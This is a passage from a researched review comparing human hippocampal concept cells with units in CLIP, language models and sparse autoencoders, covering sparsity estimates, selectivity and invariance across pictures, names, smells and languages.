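| Never measured | Responses to nearly everything else the patient knew; the effect of silencing the cell | Responses to sound, which the network can't take in; an ROC test like the human one |

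The standard deviations in the two columns are not comparable, so thirty in CLIP does not indicate six times as strong a response as five in a patient. The human cell's standard deviation measures how much its firing varies before any picture appears. CLIP has no such variation, because it gives the same activation every time it processes the same image, so its standard deviation measures how much the activation differs between images.

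The number of stimuli matters more. A patient sees too few pictures to reveal most of a cell's other responses, whereas Goh and colleagues could search millions of images and, as expected, found many more associations. The evidence from CLIP is better in this respect, and the difference in the number of stimuli may explain part of the apparent difference in selectivity.

The evidence for invariance is better for the human cell than for the Spider-Man unit. Researchers judged the cell by a fixed criterion and tested the result against chance, whereas the unit's likeness to a concept cell is based on well-chosen examples.

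The cells and units also have different functions. CLIP's units feed almost directly into the vector used to judge which caption fits an image. Goh and colleagues confirmed this for some emotion units by raising their activation on a blank image, which made the matching emotion word fit better. Human concept cells more plausibly serve memory than recognition. They can take on a new association after one or two trials, while CLIP's weights stay fixed once training ends.

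### Written words and spoken names

CLIP's image network receives text only as shapes in an image. A photograph of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider" both enter it as pixels and pass through the same layers. The network learned the meanings of many English words this way, and of some words in other languages that use the Latin alphabet, but the researchers found no words in other scripts that it could link to a meaning.

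Some human concept cells respond to both sight and sound. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 report on a hippocampal neuron that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her spoken name. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex did the same for Saddam Hussein, with a computer speaking his name. A neuron that responds to both a picture and a spoken name receives information from both the visual and auditory systems. The fair comparison for CLIP's units is with a patient's response to a written name, not a spoken one.

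CLIP's text network does not supply the second route to the image network's units, because it has its own units and training aligns only the final vectors of the two networks. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this alignment may be more like hearing a name, but they find it less interesting because the model was trained to produce it.

When an object carries a misleading written label, CLIP often names what is on the label instead of the object. Goh and colleagues compare this with the Stroop effect, in which people take longer and make more mistakes when they try to name the ink colour of a mismatched word, such as "green" printed in red. People still usually name the colour correctly, but CLIP had a very high error rate on such images.

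CLIP's unit responds to the concept whether it appears as an object or as a word, which one could take as further evidence of invariance. But the unit's activation doesn't distinguish between the two causes, and the final vector often fails to make up for this, whereas a person who sees a mislabelled apple knows that there is an apple with a label on it. In the human recordings, patients saw pictures and names separately, so we can't tell from them how the Halle Berry cell would respond to her name written across somebody else's photograph.

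CLIP does keep some information about writing itself. Goh and colleagues found units for letter patterns such as "-ing". *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) described units in newer versions of CLIP that respond to text in an image regardless of its meaning, and others that respond to objects such as mallards and film cameras.

### Can networks like CLIP predict activity in the hippocampus?

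If CLIP's units resemble concept cells, CLIP might also predict activity in the hippocampus better than networks trained on images or text alone. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, using public functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data. An fMRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

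Five healthy people had seen each of 50 images 35 times. For every pair of images, Choksi and colleagues calculated how different the two patterns of activity were across the voxels of a brain region, as 1 minus their correlation. They did the same with the activations of each network, then correlated the two sets of 1,225 distances to test whether the brain region and the network represented the images with a similar geometry.

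Even a perfect model can't predict noise, so the researchers first checked how well the distances in one person's brain agreed with those in another's. The average correlation for the whole hippocampus was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation rose above chance when they kept only the most strongly activated voxels, and it peaked with about 30 voxels, so they used the top 30.

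With these voxels, the networks trained on more than one medium did better as a group than the image networks and the language models. No difference between two individual networks was significant, including that between CLIP and an ordinary image classifier of similar design. The multimodal group reached the limit set by the agreement between people, but that limit was low in the hippocampus. The group also had a significant advantage in the fusiform region, part of the visual system outside the MTL, so the result isn't specific to where concept cells are found.

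Choksi and colleagues state that fMRI can't pick out single concept cells. Neighbouring neurons in the hippocampus typically respond to unrelated things, and a voxel combines their activity. If a cell that responded to Halle Berry fell silent and the cell next to it began responding to her instead, the scan would look the same. A voxel could also respond more strongly to some images without containing any selective cells. The study modestly supports a shared geometry but provides no evidence about whether the two systems share a format.

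Later work has used finer recordings and newer models. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* compared networks with recordings from electrodes inside the brain. At sites that passed its tests for combining vision and language, models with CLIP-like training predicted activity better than models whose architecture mixes the two media more thoroughly. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used brain scans of people who were shown 180 concepts through sentences, pictures and clouds of related words, and identified regions that represent a concept's meaning regardless of format. Both papers compared models with the pooled activity of many neurons, so neither could have detected a concept cell.

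### Units shared by pictures, text and sound

CLIP's two networks are trained together, which raises the question of whether multimodal units need joint training. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a system whose two networks were trained separately. The language model, GPT-J, was trained only on text, and the image network was trained without any text. A single linear layer, the only part trained on images with captions, converted the image network's output into input for GPT-J.

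The researchers looked for units in GPT-J that were active for an image and also made the model more likely to produce the main noun of the image's caption. One unit in layer 14 responded to the parts of images that showed horses, and its output favoured words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Across 12 kinds of object, the image regions where such units were active matched the object's outline better than those of random units did. Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring units, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while switching off as many random units had little effect.

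A unit trained on text can respond to pictures without any change to its own weights. But horses are a category, not an individual, and the large effect on captions came from thousands of units together.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) looked for units that respond to both images and text in LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers took the 50 samples that most activated each of the model's 352,256 units and checked whether the unit responded to the image, the text or both. About 5.5% clearly responded to both, and most of these were in the later layers. The researchers found a similar pattern in the newer InternVL 2.5. One unit responded to doughnuts in a picture and to the word in the picture's description.

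This criterion is much looser than the one for concept cells. It doesn't require the picture and the words to have the same meaning, although they usually did in the examples the researchers inspected. The text also came with the picture it described, so the image could have contributed to a unit's response to "doughnuts", whereas patients in the concept cell experiments saw names without pictures. The researchers also had GPT-4o describe what each multimodal unit responds to, but activations predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.235 with the real ones.

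Closer study also suggests that CLIP's units are less specific to single concepts than they first appeared. Bu and Gandelsman traced how units in a larger model of the same family affect its output. If each unit stood for a single thing, its contribution should always point in roughly the same direction. But when they restricted each unit's contribution to one direction, accuracy on a standard image test fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. They could avoid this loss by splitting each unit's contribution according to which attention heads in the next layer it passes through. One path from a butterfly unit, for example, was most active for clothing with butterflies on it. Even these paths remained partly polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the original units respond to mixtures of things, and that the entries of a sparse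 autoencoder's dictionary are more focused on single concepts.

Models that process sound allow a closer comparison with concept cells' responses to spoken names. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the units that best distinguish an angry voice from other voices, for example, with the units that best distinguish the sentence "The speaker feels angry" from similar sentences. In three models, the two sets overlapped more when sound and text matched than when they didn't. Shifting the shared units in a direction calculated from text alone could make one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, report a happy speaker for every silent recording. The study covers emotions, gender, languages and animal sounds, but not individual people, so an artificial counterpart of the Oprah Winfrey cell has yet to be found.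 It also examines sets of units rather than single ones, and the effects were weaker in one of the three models.

### Searches for grandmother cells

The closest recent match to a cell for an individual comes from text-only models. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for what they call entity cells in seven language models. For each of 200 well-known names, they inserted the name into varied phrases, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and picked the unit whose activation at the end of the name was strongest and most consistent.

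In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the unit chosen for Barack Obama seems to be very important for recalling facts about him. When the researchers multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling these facts fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump barely changed. Multiplying by −3 is a harsher intervention than silencing the unit, since it pushes the model in the opposite direction. Of the 200 units, 131 passed a test of this kind. The researchers then replaced names in questions with "X" and activated the matching unit. For questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated the unit for a different name. Misspellings of Obama's name mostly led to his unit, and versions of "Paris" in several languages mostly led to the unit for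 Paris.

However, in the list of units, Helen of Troy shares a unit with the city of Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid shares one with Madrid. The researchers measured activations at the last piece of each name, which is the same within each pair. Some entity cells may therefore respond to a word rather than to a person or place. The effects were also much less consistent outside the Qwen family.

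*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports finding no grandmother cells in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner applied the model to records from a hospital emergency department, treated diagnoses as the concepts, and measured how much each unit's activation revealed about each diagnosis, compared with other units. They defined a unit's selectivity as the share of its total score that came from one diagnosis, so a grandmother cell would have a selectivity close to 1. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the best unit was statistically significant in only two of four prediction tasks.

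In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used a newer version of TabPFN, revised measures and a stricter test against chance. They found that fewer than 1% of units were significantly tied to particular diagnoses. The leading units in the first study had responded to congenital malformations and transport accidents, but those in the second responded to mental disorders and heart disease instead. TabPFN receives no pictures or names, so both studies could test selectivity but not the invariance that made the Halle Berry cell famous.

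## Sparsity: how few units respond to how few things

Sparsity is the easiest property of a concept cell to express as a number, but researchers have used the word for different measures. Two of them can be read off a grid with a row for each unit, a column for each stimulus, and a mark wherever a stimulus activates a unit. The fraction of squares marked in a row is that unit's lifetime sparsity, and the fraction marked in a column is that stimulus's population sparsity. Their averages over the whole grid are equal, because both are the number of marks divided by the number of squares. But the same average can come from rows with similar numbers of marks, or from a few rows with many marks and many rows with almost none.

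A low value here means a sparse code. Machine-learning papers usually give the share of zeros instead, so "95% sparsity" means that 5% of the activations are nonzero.

### With and without a threshold

Marking the grid requires a threshold for what counts as a response. Treves and Rolls proposed a measure that needs no threshold and uses the firing rates themselves. If *r* is a unit's response to a stimulus, its sparsity is the squared mean response divided by the mean squared response:

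*a* = (mean of *r*)² / (mean of *r*²)

A unit that fires five spikes to one picture in 100 and none to the rest has a mean response of 0.05 spikes, which squares to 0.0025. The mean of its squared responses is 25/100, or 0.25. Dividing the first result by the second gives 0.01, the same 1% that counting responses would give. A unit that fires equally to every picture has a ratio of 1.

Now suppose the unit also fires one spike to each of the other 99 pictures. The mean rises to 1.04 and the mean square to 1.24, so the sparsity rises to 0.87, although the preferred picture still stands out clearly. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, show that when preferred stimuli are rare enough, the measure reflects only the weak background firing. They offer this as one reason why Rolls and Treves reported an average of about 0.34 for certain cells in the macaque hippocampus,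 while thresholded counts in people are 1% or less.

Thresholds work well for a neuron that is nearly silent and occasionally fires hard, but for an interneuron that fires fast all the time, a small rise above the threshold may mean very little.

### From 34 sessions to five million neurons

In the 2005 recordings, the units that responded to at least one picture responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. The average across all 993 units, including the 861 that responded to none, was about 0.4%. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues made a more careful estimate from a larger set of the same group's recordings, which covered 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Sessions averaged 42 units and 88 pictures.

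They treated each unit as binary, either responding to a picture or not, and kept the 2005 threshold of five standard deviations above baseline. They also assumed that units respond independently and all have the same sparsity *a*, the probability of responding to a random picture.

Before seeing any data, they considered every value of *a* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If a unit then responds to *s* of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

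*p*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) · C(*S*, *s*) · *a*ˢ · (1 − *a*)ˢ′, with *s*′ = *S* − *s*

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures out of *S*. For a unit that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%. For a unit that responds to none it peaks at zero, but the mean is still about 1%, because 100 pictures can't rule out a low sparsity.

Analyzing silent units one at a time makes the code look less sparse than it is. If 42 units all ignored the same 100 pictures, the estimated mean would be 1% from each unit alone but about 0.02% from all 42 together. Waydo and colleagues therefore computed one curve per session, based on how many units responded to at least one picture and how many pictures evoked at least one response, and averaged the 34 curves.

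The averaged curve peaks at 0.23% and has a mean of 0.54%, and Waydo and colleagues concluded that the sparsity most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. Two multiplications turn this into numbers of cells and concepts:

- At 0.54%, a typical stimulus activates about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the MTL.
- An adult recognizes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different objects, according to an older estimate by the psychologist Irving Biederman. At 0.54%, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

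So the code is sparse, but it is a long way from one thing per cell.

Several biases push the estimate up. An electrode probably misses most of the neurons around it because they stay silent throughout the session. In the rat hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers typically identify only one to five units. The patients also saw people and places they knew, which may evoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with representing objects, and counting them as unresponsive makes the code look too sparse. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose to 0.9%. They considered this bias small and their figure an upper bound.

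The estimated number of concepts per neuron is less certain than the percentage used to calculate it. Waydo and colleagues mention that the cells might signal which things are recent or familiar instead of identifying objects in general. If so, the memory system might track only a few hundred things at a time, and each neuron would respond to one or a few of them, though millions of neurons would still respond to each thing.

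### A few busy cells and many nearly silent ones

The estimate matches only part of the data Waydo and colleagues checked it against. With a sparsity of 0.54%, an average session should have about 16 responsive units, but they found about eight. The number of pictures that evoked a response, 16.4, was close to the predicted 17.9, so the responses were concentrated in fewer units than they would be if all units had the same sparsity.

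Magyar and Collins dropped that assumption. They used recordings published in 2008, in which patients had seen about 97 pictures per session, and counted how many pictures each unit responded to. They then looked for the sparsities that made these counts most probable. For the 1,194 units in the hippocampus, their fitted values imply the following numbers of units:

| Pictures evoking a response | Units recorded | Expected if all units share a sparsity of 0.26% | Expected if 6% of units have a sparsity of 2.6% and 94% have 0.1% |
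|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 927 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

A model in which all units have the same sparsity predicts far too many units that respond to one stimulus and almost none that respond to three. A model with two populations of different sparsity fits well in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala, and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex.

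The average over both populations is still about 0.25%, so the number of neurons that respond to a typical picture stays in the millions, but the number of concepts per neuron changes. With Biederman's 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell in the busy minority would respond to about 260 to 780 of them and a nearly silent cell to 10 to 30, so the range of 50 to 150 fits neither group.

A nearly silent cell responds to fewer than 0.1 pictures per session on average, so most of these cells never show up as responsive and are less likely to get into papers. The busy 6% account for well over half of all responses. But most of the units that responded to exactly one picture, and so look most like cells for a single thing, belong to the nearly silent majority.

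When Magyar and Collins allowed for units that mix the spikes of several neurons, the share of nearly silent neurons in the hippocampus rose to 96% and sparsity there fell to 0.06%. Counting neurons that the electrodes missed altogether would lower the sparsity further. Magyar and Collins still doubt that each cell represents only one concept. A brain probably stores hundreds of thousands of concepts or more, if individual memories count, and with a million concepts, a sparsity of 0.06% means 600 per cell. A cell could still represent a single concept if seeing one picture also activates many related concepts. For example, a cell for a remembered episode of a television series could fire at a photograph of the show's star.

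The data support a very uneven distribution of sparsities, which the average conceals, but the fit doesn't show that the hippocampus contains two kinds of neuron. Magyar and Collins note that a spread of similar sparsities would look much the same, and that a cell that almost never responds to film stars might respond often to music.

### Why another group found 26%

By contrast, *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* (Valdez, Papesh and colleagues, 2015) found that 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala each encoded an average of 26% of the objects. In the hippocampus, 28% of the neurons encoded several objects and 18% only one.

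One likely reason is that the groups counted different things. On this view, knowledge lies in small responses from thousands of neurons (Medical Xpress, 2015). Waydo and colleagues used a threshold that discards small responses by design. When they lowered it from five standard deviations to three, their mean estimate more than doubled, to 1.2%. They didn't go lower because many of the "responses" would then be random fluctuations.

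Valdez and colleagues suggest instead that neurons might have become more selective in the earlier studies because patients saw each picture repeatedly. Their own participants saw the objects in a single session that was closer to everyday viewing. Rey and colleagues found that responses weakened only partially over repeated showings, but they tested pictures that the neurons preferred, and weak responses to other pictures might fade faster. Analyzing only the first showing of each picture in the older recordings, with the same criterion for both datasets, would help separate the two explanations.

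Other work suggests that the criterion alone can make a large difference. In the marmoset recordings, far more neurons carried some information about an individual than were selective for one. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* used a decoder to identify which of five categories a picture belonged to. About 72% to 80% of the neurons contributed to decoding a given category. Most of these were informative only at certain moments, so the code was spread across many neurons but sparse in time.

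These results can all be true of the same tissue, because many neurons may shift their firing slightly for many things while a few fire strongly for one. The low percentages are the right ones to use for concept cells, which are defined by their strong, selective responses. They don't imply that the other 99% of neurons carry no information about Jennifer Aniston.

They also don't apply to the brain as a whole. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes the code in the visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse, and cites evidence that sparsity doesn't increase from the first visual area, V1, to V4. An image network could therefore closely resemble the visual cortex and still be much less sparse than the hippocampus.

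### Activations in artificial networks

Researchers can read the activity of every unit in an artificial network. Most of the evidence on sparsity in language models comes from their feed-forward layers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. The sparsity of these layers depends heavily on the activation function, such as ReLU, that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

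ReLU produces exact zeros. SiLU, a similar but smooth function, multiplies the sum by a number between 0 and 1, so −3 becomes about −0.14 and the output is almost never exactly zero. According to *Prox* (2026), current language models mostly use a version of SiLU that multiplies the result by a second weighted sum.

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter design with ReLU and with SiLU. The share of activations that were zero was 94.8% with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. When they trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training, the share was 80%. Some of the zeros in the pure ReLU model came from dead units, whose incoming weights had shrunk almost to nothing. Dead units make a layer look sparser without representing anything, so a high share of zeros doesn't prove that the units are selective.

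Training also seems to make activations sparser when the activation function allows zeros, even without an explicit reward for sparsity. A ReLU unit with random weights is off about half the time. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that in a small language model with squared ReLU, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In the finished 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-H, which also uses squared ReLU, the share was 92.7%.

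Developers can make activations much sparser. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used ReLU and added a mild penalty on the size of the activations to the training objective. Fewer than 1% of the units were then active for a typical token, with a negligible effect on performance. This is about the level that Waydo and colleagues estimated for the human MTL. But Cetin and colleagues wanted to save computing time and energy, and they could have chosen a different level by changing the strength of the penalty.

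Sparsity in SiLU models can still be measured by how many activations the model needs. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations to zero and measured how many they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's performance. Across the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, they could remove about 44% to 84% of the activations that feed the last step of each feed-forward layer. Larger models generally tolerated more removal. Before instruction tuning, the figure was 50% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 74% for the largest. That leaves about a quarter of the units active even in the largest Gemma 3 model, far more than the thresholded estimates for the MTL. But these measures differ in kind, because a neuroscientist's threshold picks out unusually strong responses, while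 Szatkowski and colleagues kept every activation the model needed to maintain its performance.

### Sparse autoencoders and the sparsity dial

Comparisons with concept cells often rely on the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find, not on a model's own units. The strengths of the features that an SAE finds in an activation vector *x* form a long list of numbers *z*, most of them zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector:

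loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ · (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity in *z*, and the experimenter chooses its weight λ. Suppose an SAE can rebuild a vector with an error of 1.0 and a total activity of 4, or with an error of 0.6 and a total activity of 10. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 1.04 and 0.70, so the second solution is better. Raising λ to 0.1 changes the losses to 1.4 and 1.6, which makes the sparser solution better. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as λ varies.

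Other SAEs have no penalty and keep a fixed number of entries. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest and sets the rest to zero. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used *K* = 32 in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and set the average number of active entries to between 80 and 320, or 0.1% to 0.4% of the dictionary. This overlaps with the range for the human MTL.

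The overlap can't by itself count as evidence that networks and brains have converged on the same kind of code, because the experimenter largely sets an SAE's average sparsity. Choosing 398 active entries, for example, would have matched the mean estimate of 0.54% exactly.

But fixing *K* sets only the average of the grid, not how activity is spread over the entries. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, studies entries that are active on more than 10% of inputs despite the sparsity constraint. A more informative comparison than the average would therefore be whether a dictionary has a highly active minority and a nearly silent majority, like the hippocampus in the analysis by Magyar and Collins.

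### Does good reconstruction reveal a sparse code?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a low reconstruction error at a given *K* is evidence of sparsity, even though the choice of *K* is not. If only 32 directions may be active at once, the reconstruction should be good only when the activations really are built from a few ingredients at a time.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, on copies of these models with random weights, and on a control in which a trained model received random noise in place of each token. Reconstruction was often far worse for the noise control, which supports the reply that not everything fits equally well. But the models with random weights gave results broadly similar to those of the trained models. They had learned nothing, although they still received real text, in which any given word is rare. The sparse structure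 may therefore have come from the text and survived the random layers, or the layers may have added some of their own.

A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave their SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. On real activations, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs.

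A stricter test would compare real activations with artificial ones that have the same mean and correlations between units but are otherwise random. This matters because data that vary mostly along a few directions are easy to rebuild from a few entries, even without sparse structure. Researchers would train the same SAE on both sets at several values of *K*. A lower error on the real activations would indicate sparse structure beyond the correlations, and repeating the comparison on an untrained network would show how much of that structure came from learning. Researchers would also have to measure the error separately for the strongest direction of variation, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that accurate reconstruction of one dominant component can hide large errors in the rest.

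The same test cannot yet be run on the human MTL because recordings there provide too little data. The 2023 SAEs were trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, each covering a whole layer. A typical screening session records about 42 units across 530 picture presentations.

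## Invariance: the same response across pictures, words and contexts

A unit that responds to one picture in 200 may be responding to the person shown or only to that particular photograph. To find out which, researchers change the stimulus and check whether the unit still responds. They can vary the view, by showing a friend in profile or in different clothes, or the medium, by replacing her face with her name or her perfume. They can also vary the language in which someone mentions her, or the context, by placing her in another story or task. Each change tests a different kind of invariance, and a unit can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

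### Photographs of one person

The 2005 recordings established that some units respond more to pictures of one person than to other pictures. But each picture was shown only six times, too few to tell whether such a unit fired twice as strongly for one photograph of Jennifer Aniston as for another. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each stimulus 30 times. Six patients saw three photographs of each person or thing, read the name on the screen and heard a computer speak it. Of 450 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 35 responded to at least one person or thing. Some responded to more than one, giving 47 pairings of a unit with a person or thing.

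In 36 of the 47 pairings, the unit was invariant to view in the usual sense. Rey and colleagues then compared the responses to pairs of photographs of the same person, using only photographs that had evoked a response. The responses differed significantly in strength for only 20% of the pairs and in timing for 8%. The researchers also trained a decoder to use a unit's spike count to identify which photograph the patient was looking at, and it did better than chance for only seven of the 35 units. For three photographs of the Argentinian celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

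This invariance is stronger than what neuroscientists report in the monkey inferotemporal cortex. A neuron there may respond more to one object than to others at every angle, but it fires more at some angles than others, so its firing still carries information about the view. Most of the human cells don't seem to carry that information. But thirty showings could miss a small difference, and several cells together might carry information about the view that a single cell's spike count doesn't.

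### Written and spoken names

Names gave a different result. When a unit responded to both a photograph and the written name, the two responses differed in strength in 35% of pairs and in timing in 44%. For spoken names, the figures were 37% and 55%. The units responded later to names than to pictures. Rey and colleagues attribute the differences to the very different routes by which pictures and names reach the MTL. *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons* supports the idea of separate routes, reporting neurons in the temporal and occipito-temporal cortex that respond specifically to spoken or to written language.

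Those percentages cover only units that responded to the name at all, and most don't:

| Recordings | Basis of the count | Share that also responded to the written name |
|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005 | 132 units that responded to at least one picture | 6% (8 units) |
| Rey and colleagues, 2020 | 47 pairings of a unit with a person or thing | 38% |
| *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 2026 | 314 units that responded to exactly one picture | 27% (86 units) |

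These numbers can't establish a trend because the studies used different methods. In 2005, the researchers presented names in only 18 of the 21 sessions, so some of the 132 units may never have been tested with one. The 2020 recordings had five times as many showings, and a lower threshold for single stimuli once a person had evoked a clear response. The 2026 study dropped 25 units that responded to more than one picture. In all three, cells meeting the strict definition were a minority of the cells that responded to pictures.

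In 28% of the 47 pairings from 2020, the unit was invariant across photographs and responded to both the written and the spoken name. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), the first systematic report of such cells, described how this invariance increases along the hierarchy of MTL areas. The 2026 counts partly fit this pattern. The written name evoked a response in 15 of 123 selective units in the parahippocampal cortex, 31 of 98 in the hippocampus and 40 of 93 in the amygdala. But in the 2020 data, responses to names were more common in the hippocampus than in the amygdala, so the order of those two areas is unsettled.

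The link between a face and a name can form quickly. According to National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues*, the 2009 recordings included neurons that responded to one of the researchers and to that researcher's written and spoken name, although the patients had met the researchers only a day or two earlier.

Responding to a name may also be a sign that a cell takes part in memory. In the 2026 study, patients learned and then retold a story made up of pictures that had evoked responses. Hippocampal cells that responded to both a picture and its name began to fire more before the patient reached that item in the retelling, with no picture of it on the screen. This increase was stronger than in the wider group of cells that had responded to exactly one picture, whether or not they responded to its name.

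### Smells

Smell is a harder test of invariance than a spoken name, because nobody learns to read or pronounce an odour. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl and colleagues had 17 patients sniff 15 odours, eight times each. In most sessions, the patients later saw pictures of the matching objects, such as an orange for the scent of orange. Of the 1,856 neurons recorded in both tasks, 321 changed their firing depending on the odour and 185 depending on the picture. Sixty-six neurons did both, compared with about 32 expected if the two properties were unrelated.

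The 66 neurons that distinguished between odours and also between pictures were not necessarily concept cells, because a neuron can do both without preferring the same object in each. A few neurons behaved more like concept cells. One in the amygdala responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word, and much less reliably to the smells of orange and anise. Another, in the piriform cortex (the main cortical area for smell), responded to liquorice in all three forms and to the smell of anise, which often flavours liquorice.

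To test whether whole populations of neurons use a common code for odours and pictures, Kehl and colleagues trained a decoder to identify objects from the neurons' responses to odours and tested it on responses to pictures, then did the reverse. The decoder worked in both directions in the amygdala, in only one in the piriform cortex, and in neither in the hippocampus. When patients misidentified a smell, activity in the hippocampus more often matched the label they chose than the odour they had sniffed. Similarly, the cluster of neurons in the 2005 study had responded to a temple that the patient mistook for the Sydney Opera House.

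Derner, Chaieb and colleagues (2025) found that some amygdala neurons also respond to words associated with smell (*Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala*). The finding concerns a class of words, so it supports a link between smells and words but does not show invariance for any one concept.

### English and Spanish

Ordinary words are a better test of invariance to language than people's names, since "Halle Berry" is the same in English and Spanish. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from the hippocampus of people who speak both languages, and concludes that the two languages draw on a single map of meaning.

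That map seems to be a property of the population of neurons. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* explains that any single neuron's activity differs when a person hears the same phrase in the other language, while the geometry across the neurons stays the same. In this report's terms, the two languages share geometry but not axes, even within one brain. The same was true of the original and rotated networks in the two-unit example at the start.

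There may be exceptions. The abstract of *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the preprint on this work, mentions "putative translation neurons", whose responses to equivalent words such as "tierra" and "earth" are correlated. Yet Yan says in the college's announcement that the brain doesn't appear to rely on one-to-one translation cells. Both can be right if such neurons exist but carry little of the shared meaning. Either way, correlated responses over many pairs of words are not enough to make a neuron a concept cell, which would have to respond strongly to "earth" and "tierra" and to almost nothing else.

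Brain scans are consistent with the population result. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), Zada, Nastase and colleagues had native speakers of English, Chinese and French listen to the same story. Using listeners of one language, they fitted a model that predicts brain activity from a language model's representation of the text, and it also predicted activity in listeners of the other languages. In Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026), people who read stories in both English and Chinese represented meaning in largely the same way for both, with finer differences between the languages. Both studies used fMRI, so neither shows how single cells respond.

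### One person in two stories

Context seems to affect cells differently in humans and other animals. A place cell that fires in one corner of a rat's enclosure may fire somewhere else, or stop firing, when the enclosure changes. This keeps memories of different occasions separate. Quian Quiroga argues that when a person meets a friend at a café and then at a station, the same cells for the friend are active both times, along with other cells for the café or the station. If human cells changed with context as the rat's do, the two meetings would activate largely different sets of cells.

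*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports the experiment behind this argument. In each session, the researchers chose two people, or sometimes two places, at least one of which had evoked a response. They wrote two short stories about each. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu Falls, runs into Jackie Chan and receives a compliment on a colourful shirt. Nine patients learned four such stories and retold them over 10 to 15 rounds.

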